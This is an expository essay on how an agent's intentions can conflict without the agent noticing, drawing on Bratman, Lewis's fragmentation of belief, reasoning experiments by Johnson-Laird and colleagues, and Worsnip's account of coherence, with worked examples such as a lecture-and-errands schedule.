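# Unnoticed conflicts among an agent's plans, and how they are detected

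## Intentions, plans and what it means for them to conflict

In both philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that holds beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a household robot or a program that books travel. Agents usually commit to several future actions at once, and these commitments can conflict. Sometimes the agent knows about the conflict. Other times it has all the information it needs to notice the conflict but has never put it together, so it carries on with plans that cannot all succeed. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is irrational, and computer scientists have written programs that search plans for conflicts of this kind.

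Most of the vocabulary comes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, whose book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) influenced both fields.

### Intentions and desires

An intention is a commitment to do something. Unlike a mere desire, it shapes the agent's further planning and resists reconsideration. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. There is nothing wrong with having both desires, since people often want incompatible things. But if he intends to do both while knowing that he can't, he has made a mistake for which others could fairly criticise him.

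An agent weighs a desire against other considerations before deciding what to do, whereas an intention ends the weighing. Bratman writes that once he intends to play basketball "the matter is settled", and he need not go on listing pros and cons (quoted in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues, 2017). In his view, even an agent's strongest desire may involve no commitment to act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) makes resistance to reconsideration part of what an intention is. Once an agent has settled on a course, it normally reopens the question only when some relevant belief or desire changes. An agent with limited time needs this stability because it cannot deliberate again at every moment.

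On Bratman's account, trying to do something is not the same as intending it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, with a reward for hitting the target in either game. The machines are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets, and he knows this. Each target is hard to hit, so he tries for each. Bratman concludes that he intends to hit neither target in particular, because otherwise he would hold two intentions that he knows to be incompatible, yet his strategy is reasonable. Some philosophers reject that conclusion. The case still matters for detecting conflicts, because an agent may be aiming at more things than it intends, and incompatible aims may be harmless.

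### Plans and partial plans

The word "plan" can mean either a recipe, which someone may know without following, or the state of having adopted a course of action. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) propose a design for a reasoning agent that stores the two separately, and they use "plan" only for what the agent has adopted. This restriction matters here because only adopted plans can conflict. For example, knowing recipes for an omelette and a cake creates no conflict, but deciding to make both tonight does if there are only enough eggs for one.

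Intentions are the elements of plans. Plans are nearly always partial, meaning that they fix some ends or steps and leave others for later. Bratman and colleagues describe an agent who plans to give a lecture until noon, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and fetch her child from school. Her plan has a gap in time because she has not decided what to do between the meeting and the trip to the school. It also has gaps in structure because she means to buy the book but has not chosen a route to the shop or a card to pay with.

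Whether plans conflict depends partly on the details they leave open. Suppose an agent intends to buy a book and to spend all her cash at lunch. These plans may be compatible, since she may be able to pay for the book by card, but they conflict if she plans to buy it with cash. A partial plan therefore conflicts with the agent's other plans only if every way of completing it is incompatible with them, and a conflict can arise later, when she fills in a detail.

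van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, give this idea a mathematical form. They picture the agent's options as a tree of successive choices. A partial plan assigns an action to some of the choice points, and it counts as a plan only if at least one complete plan agrees with it at all of those points. They then require that whenever an agent intends two such plans of action, it also intends their union, which must itself be a plan. Since the agent can join that union to a further plan, and the same rule applies again, the requirement covers the whole collection as well as each pair.

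### Strong consistency

Intentions help an agent coordinate what it does now with what it does later and with what other people do. Bratman argues that they can do this only if they fit together. He calls intentions weakly consistent if the agent could combine them into one plan without internal contradiction, and strongly consistent if the combined plan would also be consistent with the agent's beliefs. Roughly, the agent should be able to carry out all of its plans together in a world where its beliefs are true.

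In symbols, let B be the set of the agent's beliefs and I the set of its intentions, and for each intention i let do(i) be the statement that the agent carries out i. The intentions are strongly consistent when

B ∪ { do(i) : i ∈ I } has a model.

A model of a set of statements is a way the world might be that makes all of them true. If the statements describing an agent's beliefs and intentions have no model, its intentions cannot all be fulfilled in a world that fits its beliefs, so they conflict.

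This is a standard for agents, not a law of psychology. Speaks (2004) stresses in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* that Bratman's principles allow that an agent can have intentions that don't fit its beliefs. They imply only that such an agent is open to criticism.

The standard also does not require an agent to believe that it will succeed. Bratman intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but he knows he may well forget once he is on his bicycle. He does not believe that he will stop, but his intention meets the standard because he does not believe that he won't. van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, make the same point about a train to Paris: someone who intends to take it need not believe that tickets remain, but must not believe that they have sold out. The idea comes from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. *AGM-Style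 Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) quotes his remark that planners take "an optimistic stance" and add actions freely as long as these are consistent with current beliefs.

The formula works only if "carrying out" an intention is defined carefully. The main example in van Zee and colleagues is a household robot called Bobby, which considers buying food and then buying cleaning equipment. It believes that it can afford either purchase but not both. Adding "Bobby buys food" and "Bobby buys equipment" to Bobby's beliefs need not produce a contradiction in their logic, because an action can occur on a path where its precondition (here, having enough money) does not hold. They therefore require the agent's beliefs to leave open at least one course of events in which the preconditions of the whole sequence of intended actions hold. For the formula above, this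 means that B has to contain the agent's beliefs about what each action requires, and that do(i) has to be false wherever those requirements fail.

Even the stricter test can pass plans that nobody would want, because it requires only that some suitable course of events be possible. Van Zee and colleagues acknowledge that Bobby's intentions may count as coherent if Bobby could rob a bank between the two purchases, however much it would prefer not to.

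Bratman adds the proviso that the agent's beliefs are themselves consistent. If the set of beliefs B has no model, then no larger set that contains B has one, so every collection of intentions fails the test and the result is no guide to whether the plans conflict. For example, an agent that believes that a cousin's wedding is on 5 June, that it is also on 6 June, and that it takes place on only one day would fail even if it intended only to drink a glass of water.

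An agent's expectations about its own conduct can make this test fail. Someone who intends to be home by six usually also expects to be home by six. If B includes such an expectation for every intention, B is inconsistent on its own whenever the intentions conflict, and the test cannot separate bad plans from bad beliefs. Van Zee and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the beliefs that do not depend on what the agent decides to do, and deriving the agent's expectations from those beliefs and its intentions. B should contain only the independent beliefs.

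### Latent, believed and factual conflict

Bobby's shopping trip can go wrong in three ways, illustrated here with invented prices. Suppose he has 50 euros and intends to buy both food and equipment.

In a believed conflict, the agent believes it cannot satisfy all of its intentions. For example, Bobby has looked at the prices and concluded that it cannot afford both purchases, but still intends to make both.

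In a latent conflict, the agent cannot satisfy all of its intentions if its beliefs are true, but it has not inferred this. For example, an agent called Bobby intends to buy food and equipment. It believes that the food costs 30 euros and the equipment 25, and it knows its budget, but it has not added the two costs and so has not noticed that they exceed the budget.

In a factual conflict, the facts make it impossible to carry out all of the agent's intentions, although the agent's beliefs do not rule out doing so. For example, Bobby believes that the food costs 30 euros and the equipment 15, but the shop raised the price of the equipment to 25 overnight.

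Believed and latent conflicts both violate strong consistency. A factual conflict does not, since there is a possible world in which Bobby's beliefs are true and it buys everything. Van Hees and Roy's general rule is that a rational plan has to be feasible in the world as the agent believes it to be, but need not be feasible in the world as it is. Bobby therefore needs new information, such as the price on the tag, to discover a factual conflict. It can discover a latent conflict just by reasoning from what it already believes, and a program with access to those beliefs could do that reasoning for it.

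The border between latent and factual conflict is not always sharp. Bratman concedes that his account of consistency faces "deep problems" like those that arise for beliefs about the morning star and the evening star, which are both the planet Venus. An amateur astronomer who has never learned this might intend to photograph the morning star this year and never to photograph the evening star. She cannot possibly do both, but nothing she believes rules it out. If a model only has to satisfy the identities the agent believes, which is the natural reading of the formula, her conflict is factual.

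### Conflict and means-end incoherence

Plans can also fail because something is missing from them. An agent is means-end incoherent when it intends an end and believes that it must intend some means to achieve that end, but does not intend the means. For example, a traveller might intend to fly home on Sunday evening and believe that she must decide now how to get to the airport, but not have decided. Her existing intentions are compatible, but she lacks an intention about how to get to the airport.

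Bratman requires an agent to fill in a partial plan only as far as the agent believes is necessary at the time, so a plan can be partial without being incoherent. The traveller can cure her incoherence by adding an intention, for instance to take a taxi. Adding intentions never resolves a conflict, because a set of statements without a model still has none after more are added. To resolve a conflict, the agent has to give up or alter an intention, or change a belief.

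However, fixing an incoherent plan can create a conflict with another plan. In Bratman's version of the airport case, he also plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon. An afternoon limousine would supply the missing means of getting to the airport but conflict with the meeting. A taxi after the meeting would get him there without the conflict.

### The lecture, the visitor and the hire car

Consider an agent that is sitting in a lecture hall at 11:00, with a hire car outside. It has three intentions:

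- to stay at the lecture until 12:00;
- to collect a visitor in person from the station, where the visitor will be from 12:00 to 12:30;
- to return the hire car to the depot by 13:00.

The agent believes that the hall is 25 minutes from the station and 30 minutes from the depot, and that the station and the depot are 40 minutes apart in either direction. It also believes that there is no faster way to make any of these trips. Greeting the visitor and handing over the car take no time, an assumption that makes the agent's schedule easier to meet.

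| Intentions | Schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture and visitor | Leave hall 12:00, station 12:25 | Both met |
| Lecture and car | Leave hall 12:00, depot 12:30 | Both met |
| Visitor and car | Leave hall 11:35, station 12:00, depot 12:40 | Both met |
| All three, station first | Leave hall 12:00, station 12:25, depot 13:05 | Car 5 minutes late |
| All three, depot first | Leave hall 12:00, depot 12:30, station 13:10 | Visitor left 40 minutes earlier |

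A little algebra shows that no schedule works. Let s be the time at which the agent collects the visitor and d the time at which it returns the car, both in minutes after noon. The visitor's window requires s ≤ 30, and the depot's deadline requires d ≤ 60. Staying for the whole lecture means s ≥ 25 and d ≥ 30. Because of the distance between the station and the depot, either d ≥ s + 40 or s ≥ d + 40. If the agent goes to the station first, d is at least 65, which is past the deadline. If it goes to the depot first, s is at least 70, well after the visitor's window closes.

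The three intentions therefore have no model together with the agent's beliefs, although any two of them do. A checker that compared the intentions only two at a time would miss the conflict. Van Hees and Roy's rule about unions would expose it, because the agent would have to add returning the car to the combined plan for the lecture and the visitor, and no complete plan contains both.

The conflict is latent because the agent believes every premise of this calculation but has never worked it through. It would become a believed conflict if the agent worked out that it could not reach the depot before 13:05. If the agent instead believed that the drive from station to depot took 30 minutes, when it actually takes 40, the conflict would be factual, because by its own beliefs it would arrive in time, at 12:55.

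The agent can also make the opposite error. Suppose it believes the drive takes 40 minutes when it actually takes 30. It stays to the end of the lecture, collects the visitor, and returns the car at 12:55. All its plans succeeded, but they were in latent conflict all morning because the agent's beliefs ruled out carrying out all of them.

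## How an agent can miss a conflict among its own plans

The agent in the lecture hall example never did the calculation that would have shown that its plans conflicted. Sometimes an agent has all the relevant beliefs in mind but fails to combine them. In other cases the beliefs never come to mind together, perhaps because the agent uses them in different settings or made one plan months before the other. The most common formal models of belief do not allow for either kind of failure.

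### Logical omniscience

Philosophers often represent an agent's beliefs by the set of possible worlds that the agent has not ruled out. The agent believes a statement if it is true in every world in the set. Suppose a man believes that it is Sunday and that the shop shuts at four on Sundays. The shop shuts at four today in every world where both beliefs are true, so on this model he also believes that it shuts at four today. The same is true of conclusions that take a much longer argument to reach. The assumption that an agent believes everything its beliefs entail is called logical omniscience.

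This assumption leaves no room for latent conflict. If an agent's intentions i₁, …, iₙ violate strong consistency, its beliefs B entail that at least one of them will fail:

B ⊨ ¬( do(i₁) ∧ … ∧ do(iₙ) ).

A logically omniscient agent believes everything that its beliefs, B, entail. If its intentions violate strong consistency, B entails that it can't carry them all out, so the agent believes this and the violation is a believed conflict. The agent can still run into factual conflicts, because it may not believe every relevant fact.

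One way to account for latent conflict is to distinguish explicit beliefs, which the agent holds in a form it can use, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. The lecture agent believes only implicitly that it can't do everything it intends.

The line between explicit and implicit beliefs is hard to draw. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan retells Robert Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who makes excellent moves but gives his friends sincere, terrible advice about strategy. The player can use what he believes about chess when he moves a piece, but not when he explains how to play, so his beliefs are explicit for one purpose and at best implicit for another. Likewise, an agent might be able to tell a passenger that a drive takes 40 minutes, yet not use that knowledge when deciding whether to take on another errand.

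In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes a similar failure in his own chess, when he made a move that let his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Someone could explain the mistake to him step by step without telling him anything new, since he already knew where each piece could go. He concludes that he had the information but failed to put it together. Some theorists would instead add impossible worlds to the model, so that an agent can treat a contradiction as possible. Schwarz finds this unhelpful because he can't say which impossible situation he would have had in mind, though it was surely not one in which the bishop couldn't move.

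### Beliefs that guide different actions

Egan describes a friend who was watching a film on television when a thunderstorm cut off the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. When it didn't start, the friend was embarrassed rather than puzzled. To explain this behavior, we have to suppose both that the friend went upstairs expecting the computer to work and that the friend already knew computers need electricity, which is why the failure was embarrassing.

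David Lewis gave the best-known example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. As Egan fills in the story, Lewis would point one way for north when he was on the street and another way when he was on the train. Each answer fitted a possible layout of the town, so he did not behave like someone who thought the layout was impossible.

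Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented. On this account, which Stalnaker and Egan also defend, a person has several bodies of belief, or fragments, each consistent in itself and each guiding action in its own contexts. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of a person steering by an atlas instead of a single map. In the usual version, a person is logically omniscient within each fragment, believing everything that follows from it, but may not believe what follows only from two fragments together.

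Egan pairs each fragment with a description of the behaviour it guides, because a list of fragments is not enough to predict what someone will do. The description has to name the activity, not just the situation, because the chess player makes moves and gives advice in the same room at the same time.

Two intentions can clash when an agent forms them under different fragments of its beliefs. Suppose someone repairing a light fitting intends to keep the electricity off until nine in the evening. While thinking about work, the same person forms the intention to send a report from the desktop computer by eight. The belief that the computer needs mains power belongs to the fragment about wiring, which guides the repair but not the planning of the evening's work. Each intention is consistent with the fragment under which it was formed, but the two intentions and both fragments are jointly inconsistent,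 so the conflict is latent.

Lewis's case is different because his belief fragments contradict each other, so we can't use the test of strong consistency to assess his plans. The person repairing the light has consistent beliefs but conflicting plans.

### Norby's objection

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby accepts that cases like Lewis's are common but denies that fragments explain them. He first objects that fragments do not match any division psychologists have found in the mind. For example, people store memories of animals in a different system from memories of tools. But a picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses while facts about spiders stay dormant. Suppose someone believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. A fragmentationist would have to put some of these beliefs in different fragments,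 even though all may be in the same memory system.

A suggestion by the psychologists Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (2004), has the same problem. They propose that people keep beliefs about unrelated subjects, such as Walt Whitman and golf, in separate sets, which makes it easier to keep each set consistent. That may be true, but it cannot explain how a person can have inconsistent beliefs that are all about the streets of one town.

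A fragmentationist could reply that fragments are only a useful way to model behaviour. Norby then asks what the model explains. Its central law would be that you act as if a belief is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But for a fragment to be active is nothing more than for it to guide your behaviour. The law therefore amounts to the claim that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true.

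A weaker law, that believers act on their beliefs in some circumstances, is too easy to satisfy, because someone who merely accepts a claim can also act as a believer would. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were to keep the conversation going. The difference between accepting a claim and believing it matters for plans too. If you go along with a friend's remark that the last train leaves at ten, while knowing that it leaves at eleven, your plan to catch the eleven o'clock train does not conflict with anything you believe.

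Egan shares some of this worry. If a theorist can invent a new fragment for every situation, fragmentation will fit any behaviour and explain none of it. He mentions two constraints that could prevent this. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo require that the conditions under which a person can use a belief be coarse enough to reveal a pattern instead of listing individual reactions. Joseph Bendana and Eric Mandelbaum require fragments to correspond to how the mind actually stores information. Egan considers the choice of constraint an open and urgent question.

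Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, suggests another reply, taken from Christopher Cherniak, which is that research on memory could show when each fragment becomes active. Norby anticipates this reply. He argues that if psychologists discover what conditions bring particular beliefs to mind, fragments will add nothing to the explanation.

I think that is a good explanation, but it doesn't undermine the idea of latent conflict. An agent can fail to infer that its plans conflict whether its beliefs are organized as fragments, a network of associations or one long list.

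Johnston's own objection is that people sometimes reason with two fragments at once. Her example is a smoker who has just resolved to quit for the fourth time and is deciding whether to give away her cigarettes. Given her record, the smoker believes that she will smoke again, but because she has resolved to quit, she also believes that she won't. Johnston thinks that she needs both beliefs to decide well. If so, reasoning with two fragments together does not always remove the inconsistency between them.

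Schwarz thinks fragmentation is promising but too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. In the lecture example, the agent has to combine three times of day with three travel times and then consider two possible routes, so it might fail even with every figure in front of it.

### Intentions adopted at different times

Suppose a woman books a dentist's appointment in January for three o'clock on 3 June. In May, her son asks whether she is free at three o'clock on 3 June to come to his school play, and she promises to be there. She would give the right date if anyone asked when she was going to the dentist, but the appointment does not come to mind when her son asks about that date.

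Johnston describes a case of Elga and Rayo's with the same structure, in which whether Jack can use a piece of information depends on the question he is asked. When someone asks who Beatrice Ogden is, he can say that she lives in apartment 2H, but when someone asks who lives in apartment 2H, he has no idea.

Research on memory helps explain why old commitments are easy to overlook. According to Norby, whether a person retrieves a memory depends partly on how recently they last retrieved it, how often they have rehearsed it, and whether something in their surroundings serves as a cue. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". Similarly, a woman who has not thought about her dentist appointment for months is unlikely to be reminded of it by a conversation about a school play.

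Her conflict is latent because she still has the relevant beliefs. If she had forgotten the appointment so completely that nothing could remind her of it, it would be hard to say that she still intended to keep it, and her plan to go to the play would have no second intention to conflict with.

An agent that adopts intentions one at a time can miss a conflict among them even if it remembers them all. Suppose the lecture agent signed up for the lecture on Monday, hired the car on Tuesday, and on Wednesday agreed to collect the visitor. It might then check the pickup against the lecture and against the car separately, find no problem either time, and miss a conflict among all three.

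Readers similarly miss inconsistencies in stories. In *Robinson Crusoe*, the hero takes off his clothes to swim out to a wreck and, once aboard, fills his pockets with biscuit. Johnson-Laird and colleagues remark that nobody notices such an inconsistency when enough text separates the two details.

### A belief that changes after the plan is made

In one version of the lecture example, the agent's conflict was factual because it underestimated the drive from the station to the depot. Suppose that at 11:15 it hears the correct travel time on the radio and believes it, but doesn't recheck its schedule. The conflict is now latent. The agent knows the one fact it was missing and could discover the conflict by reasoning alone, but nothing in particular prompts it to.

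Egan argues that new information often reaches only part of what a person believes. In the power-cut case, his friend learnt that the electricity was off and concluded that the television wouldn't work, but drew no conclusion about the computer. Egan adds that if people updated every fragment of their beliefs with every piece of news, the fragments would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to explain how they had come to differ in the first place.

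An agent can also miss a conflict by relying on an outdated conclusion. Egan notes that when people give up a belief, they do not always give up everything they inferred from it. The lecture agent might accept the new travel time but still believe that it can fit everything in, which it inferred from the old one. That conclusion contradicts its new beliefs. Anyone checking its plans should therefore start from the travel times, not from the agent's earlier conclusion that everything fits.

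### Oedipus and the problem of two descriptions

In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, Oedipus intends to marry Jocasta and also intends never to marry his mother. Jocasta is his mother, so he can't do both. He doesn't notice the conflict because he believes that his mother is Merope, the queen of Corinth, who brought him up. If his beliefs were true, he could marry Jocasta without marrying his mother, so no amount of reasoning from them would reveal the problem. His conflict is therefore factual rather than latent, like that of the astronomer who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star.

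For the conflict to be latent, Oedipus would need beliefs that entail that Jocasta is his mother, without having drawn that conclusion. The play comes close to this. Oedipus has been married to Jocasta for years, and he intends to remain her husband and not to be his mother's husband. Jocasta tells him that her first husband, Laius, pinned their baby's ankles together and had him abandoned on a mountain. Later a messenger from Corinth tells Oedipus that he was a foundling with pierced ankles, and that he came from one of Laius's herdsmen. If Oedipus believes both stories, and believes that only one baby fits them, then his beliefs entail that Jocasta is his mother, and he is in latent conflict until he draws that conclusion.

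Oedipus must also stop believing that Merope is his mother, as the messenger's news gives him reason to do. Otherwise his beliefs alone would be inconsistent, as Lewis's were.

The same thing can happen with units of measurement. Schwarz points out that someone might be confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature, because he is unsure about the Fahrenheit scale.

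Suppose a gardener intends to keep her greenhouse below 50 degrees Fahrenheit for one plant and above 12 degrees Celsius for another. If she doesn't know how the two scales are related, her beliefs don't rule out doing both, and her conflict is factual on the reading of the formula used for the astronomer. If she knows the conversion rule but has not applied it, her conflict is latent, and she could expose it by calculating that 50 degrees Fahrenheit is (50 − 32) × 5/9 = 10 degrees Celsius. Thinking of one thing under two descriptions therefore leads to latent conflict only if the agent also has beliefs that connect the descriptions.

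### Experiments on detecting inconsistency

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies that ask people whether a set of statements could all be true. In *Illusions in reasoning about consistency* (2000), Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and colleagues proposed that people answer by trying to imagine a possibility, called a mental model, in which every statement is true. If people find one, they judge the set consistent. This should be easier when the first possibility they think of works than when they have to look for another.

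To test this, the researchers gave problems of three sentences each to 522 of the best high-school graduates in Italy. One problem was about what is on a table:

- If there isn't an apple, there is a banana.
- If there is a banana, there is a cherry.
- There isn't an apple, and there is a cherry.

On reading the first sentence, people imagine a table with a banana and no apple. They add a cherry after the second, and the third is consistent with what they have imagined. In another version, the first two sentences were "there is an apple or there is a banana" and "there isn't a banana or there is a cherry". People tend to start this version by imagining an apple, which the third sentence rules out, so they have to start again. Participants were 15% more accurate on problems of the first kind, and did slightly better on consistent sets than on inconsistent ones.

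In a follow-up reported in *Models of Consistency*, Legrenzi, Girotto and Johnson-Laird (2003) also asked participants to describe the object the sentences were about. Participants got 97% of the problems right when the first possibility worked and 39% when it didn't.

The theory also predicts illusions, because people tend to keep track of what is true in each possibility and lose track of what is false. In one problem from the 2000 paper, the first statement is that there is a pin or a bolt (or both) on the table, or else a bolt and a nail. The second is that there is a bolt and a nail. Most people said both statements could be true. But "or else" means exactly one of the two alternatives in the first statement holds. If there is a bolt and a nail, both alternatives hold, since the bolt alone is enough to make the first one true, so the two statements are inconsistent.

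Legrenzi and colleagues tested 459 people on six types of illusion and six types of control problem, which the theory predicted they would answer correctly. Participants answered 27% of the illusions and 86% of the controls correctly, and only 11 people went against the trend. The illusions persisted when the researchers replaced "or else" with an explicit instruction that only one of the assertions was true.

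*Illusions of consistency in quantified assertions* (Kunze, Khemlani and colleagues, 2010) extended the work to statements such as "all of the artists are barbers". The researchers recruited 28 people online, none with training in logic, and gave each of them 18 problems. Some problems used "or else" and others used "if and only if".

| Type of problem | Illusions: correct | Controls: correct |
|---|---|---|
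| "Or else", consistent | 36% | 85% |
| "Or else", inconsistent | 7% | 75% |
| "If and only if", consistent | 43% | 80% |

The second row is the most relevant to missed conflicts. Participants judged inconsistent statements consistent 93% of the time when the problem was designed to mislead them, and 25% of the time when it wasn't. They also made the opposite error, calling consistent statements inconsistent in 64% of the "or else" illusions. The sample was small, but the overall gap between illusions and controls was similar to that in the much larger 2003 study.

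People can learn to avoid some of these errors. Yang and Johnson-Laird, in *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning* (2000), found that the gap between illusions and controls disappeared when they told participants to work out both the case where a statement is true and the case where it is false.

None of these studies asked people about their own intentions. Kelly, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's work on descriptions of events in time, *The model theory explains how people reason about durations* (2020), is perhaps the closest to everyday planning. Their three studies supported the prediction that such problems are harder when people have to consider more than one arrangement of events. The lecture agent has to do this when it compares going to the station first with going to the depot first.

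The error rates probably do not carry over to real plans. Participants had all of the statements in front of them and knew to look for inconsistencies, whereas someone making plans has to remember older commitments and may never think to check. But people also have a lot of practice with their own schedules, and more reason to get them right than to solve experimental puzzles. The experiments do show that people often miss an inconsistency even when they can see every statement, so an agent can miss a conflict among its plans even if it has forgotten none of them.

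## What happens to conflicting intentions when the agent becomes aware of them

An agent that has missed a conflict among its plans may keep all of them for months. Once it sees the conflict, it usually gives something up. For example, a woman who has promised to be at a school play remembers that she has a dentist appointment at the same time, and rings the dentist to change it. Some philosophers think this tendency explains what it is for attitudes to be incoherent.

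### Worsnip's account

Worsnip argues in *What is (in)coherence?* that a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is in the nature of those attitudes that anyone who holds them all is disposed, under conditions of full transparency, to give up at least one. The definition is meant to capture what contradictory beliefs, circular preferences and failures to intend the means to one's ends have in common. He counts the absence of an attitude as an attitude, because people can be incoherent through lacking an intention.

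Intentions are incoherent only if the disposition to drop one on noticing both comes from the nature of the attitudes and is present in everyone who has them. In *What (in)coherence is not*, Fink gives the example of someone scared of becoming obese, who might intend to eat sugar and also intend to eat butter, and drop one of these intentions on noticing both. These intentions are still coherent, because the person drops one out of fear.

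A disposition can exist without being triggered, as a glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. Worsnip's account therefore allows people to have incoherent attitudes. In one of his examples, you know that a friend's partner is cheating on her. You intend to be the one who tells her, and you believe that the only way to do so is to phone her today. The call would be awkward, so you avoid thinking about both facts at once and never form the intention to phone. But suppose you said aloud that you intend to tell her, that you can do so only by phoning today, and that you do not intend to phone. Worsnip thinks this would sound like a joke, and that you would not really intend to tell her, though you might wish to.

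In another of his examples, a philosopher makes a mistake like the lecture agent's by comparing his options two at a time. He prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on his article. He compares the article with the shelter and rules out the shelter, then compares the article with television and chooses television. He never compares television with the shelter, so he doesn't notice that his preferences are circular. If he had all three options vividly in mind, he would feel pressure to change one of the preferences.

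### What full transparency covers

Under full transparency, the agent "knows, and explicitly and consciously believes, that she has the states in question". Worsnip adds that no self-deception, mental fragmentation or failure of self-knowledge affects her view of those attitudes. Way's (2022) review of Worsnip's book, also titled *Fitting Things Together*, describes full transparency roughly as being consciously aware of all the relevant attitudes at once.

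This definition concerns the agent's knowledge of its own mind. It doesn't require the agent to have drawn any conclusion from its beliefs or, as Worsnip says explicitly, to recognise that its attitudes violate a requirement. Worsnip also rules out fragmentation, but only fragmentation that concerns the attitudes in question, so the agent may still miss conclusions that follow from its beliefs. On the usual model, a person believes everything that follows from a single fragment, but people can fail to combine seven or eight facts even when they have them all in mind.

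An agent can be aware of all its intentions and still not notice that some of them conflict, because noticing the conflict takes a further inference. This makes little difference when the inference is short. A woman thinking about both a dentist's appointment at three and a school play at three will see the problem at once.

Way argues that short inferences raise a different problem for Worsnip. Suppose someone believes p and believes that if p then q, but doesn't believe q. Way finds it hard to imagine this person thinking about both beliefs without being at all disposed to believe q. Worsnip's account then seems to imply that the person is incoherent even if the two beliefs never come to mind. Many philosophers reject that result because it would require people to believe trivial consequences of what they already believe. Way reports that Worsnip also rejects it in his book.

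Worsnip's paper leaves open whether logical consistency is a genuine requirement of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) likewise reports only that holding "(obviously)" inconsistent beliefs is commonly thought irrational. Its example is someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. The lecture agent's conflict is much less obvious than hers.

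### The lecture agent before and after it adds up the times

Suppose that at 11:10 the lecture agent is aware of its three intentions and its beliefs about the travel times but has not added up the times. Even under these conditions of full transparency, the agent may feel no pressure to change its plans.

A defender of Worsnip could say that the agent has the right disposition but it works slowly, because anyone who keeps these figures in mind will tend to start adding them. However, some agents would never add them, and Worsnip requires every agent with these attitudes to have the disposition. On a strict reading, then, his account does not classify the agent's attitudes at 11:10 as incoherent, even though they violate strong consistency.

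He could extend full transparency to include everything that follows from the agent's beliefs. The account would then give the expected verdict, but nobody has ever been in that condition, so it is hard to say what anyone would be disposed to do in it. Including only the conclusions that the agent could reach with modest effort would be more realistic, but it would make the line between coherent and incoherent intentions vague.

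By 11:20 the agent has done the calculation and is aware of its three intentions and of its belief that they cannot all succeed. Worsnip's account handles this situation well. It predicts that the agent will change at least one of its intentions or beliefs, but not which one. The agent might leave the lecture early, ask a colleague to collect the visitor, or ask the depot for another five minutes. It might also look for a faster road and give up its belief about the 40-minute drive.

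### Lee's stronger view

The philosopher Wooram Lee takes a stronger view, that when all of the relevant attitudes are active at once, an agent who violates coherence does not count as having them. An attitude is active when it is currently engaged in the agent's thinking. Your belief about your address, for example, is not active while you are asleep.

In a view close to Lee's, Worsnip says that an apparent intention is not really an intention if it would put the agent in sustained and transparent violation of a coherence requirement. But because the violation has to be sustained, his view, unlike Lee's, allows an agent to see that two of its intentions conflict and hold both for a moment before dropping one.

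If Lee is right, conflicting intentions can exist only while at least one of the relevant attitudes is inactive. The woman with the dentist's appointment can also intend to go to the play because she isn't thinking about the appointment when she makes her promise. The same applies to believed conflicts. If Bobby the robot has concluded that it can't afford both food and equipment but still intends to buy both, either that conclusion or one of the intentions must be inactive, perhaps while Bobby is busy choosing vegetables.

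The lecture agent at 11:10 is a harder case. All of its intentions and beliefs about travel times are active, but it hasn't added up the times. If coherence requires strong consistency, Lee's view implies that the agent lacks at least one of these attitudes. That is difficult to accept, since the agent would sincerely report each of them and is preparing for all three errands. The view is more plausible if it applies only to conflicts that are obvious once the attitudes are active, or only when the agent also believes that its intentions conflict. Restricted in either way, the view allows the agent to have all three intentions at 11:10 but not at 11:20.

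Both philosophers have to deal with people who say they knowingly hold incoherent attitudes. Worsnip considers a philosopher who thinks some contradictions are true and claims to believe both p and not-p. He replies that any substantial theory of belief will imply that some people are wrong about what they believe, so we needn't accept every such report. He also says that his account is a way of interpreting people's behaviour, not of predicting it from the armchair. But this means that an agent who appears to keep two conflicting intentions can't count as evidence against the account, because Worsnip can always say that one of them was a wish.

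### Weakness of will

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is failing to intend what you believe you ought to do. It often seems to persist even when you are aware of it. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, point out that someone could believe that he ought to apologise for being rude, know that he isn't going to, and stay that way indefinitely. If akrasia is incoherent, people can sustain some incoherent attitudes while fully aware that they have them.

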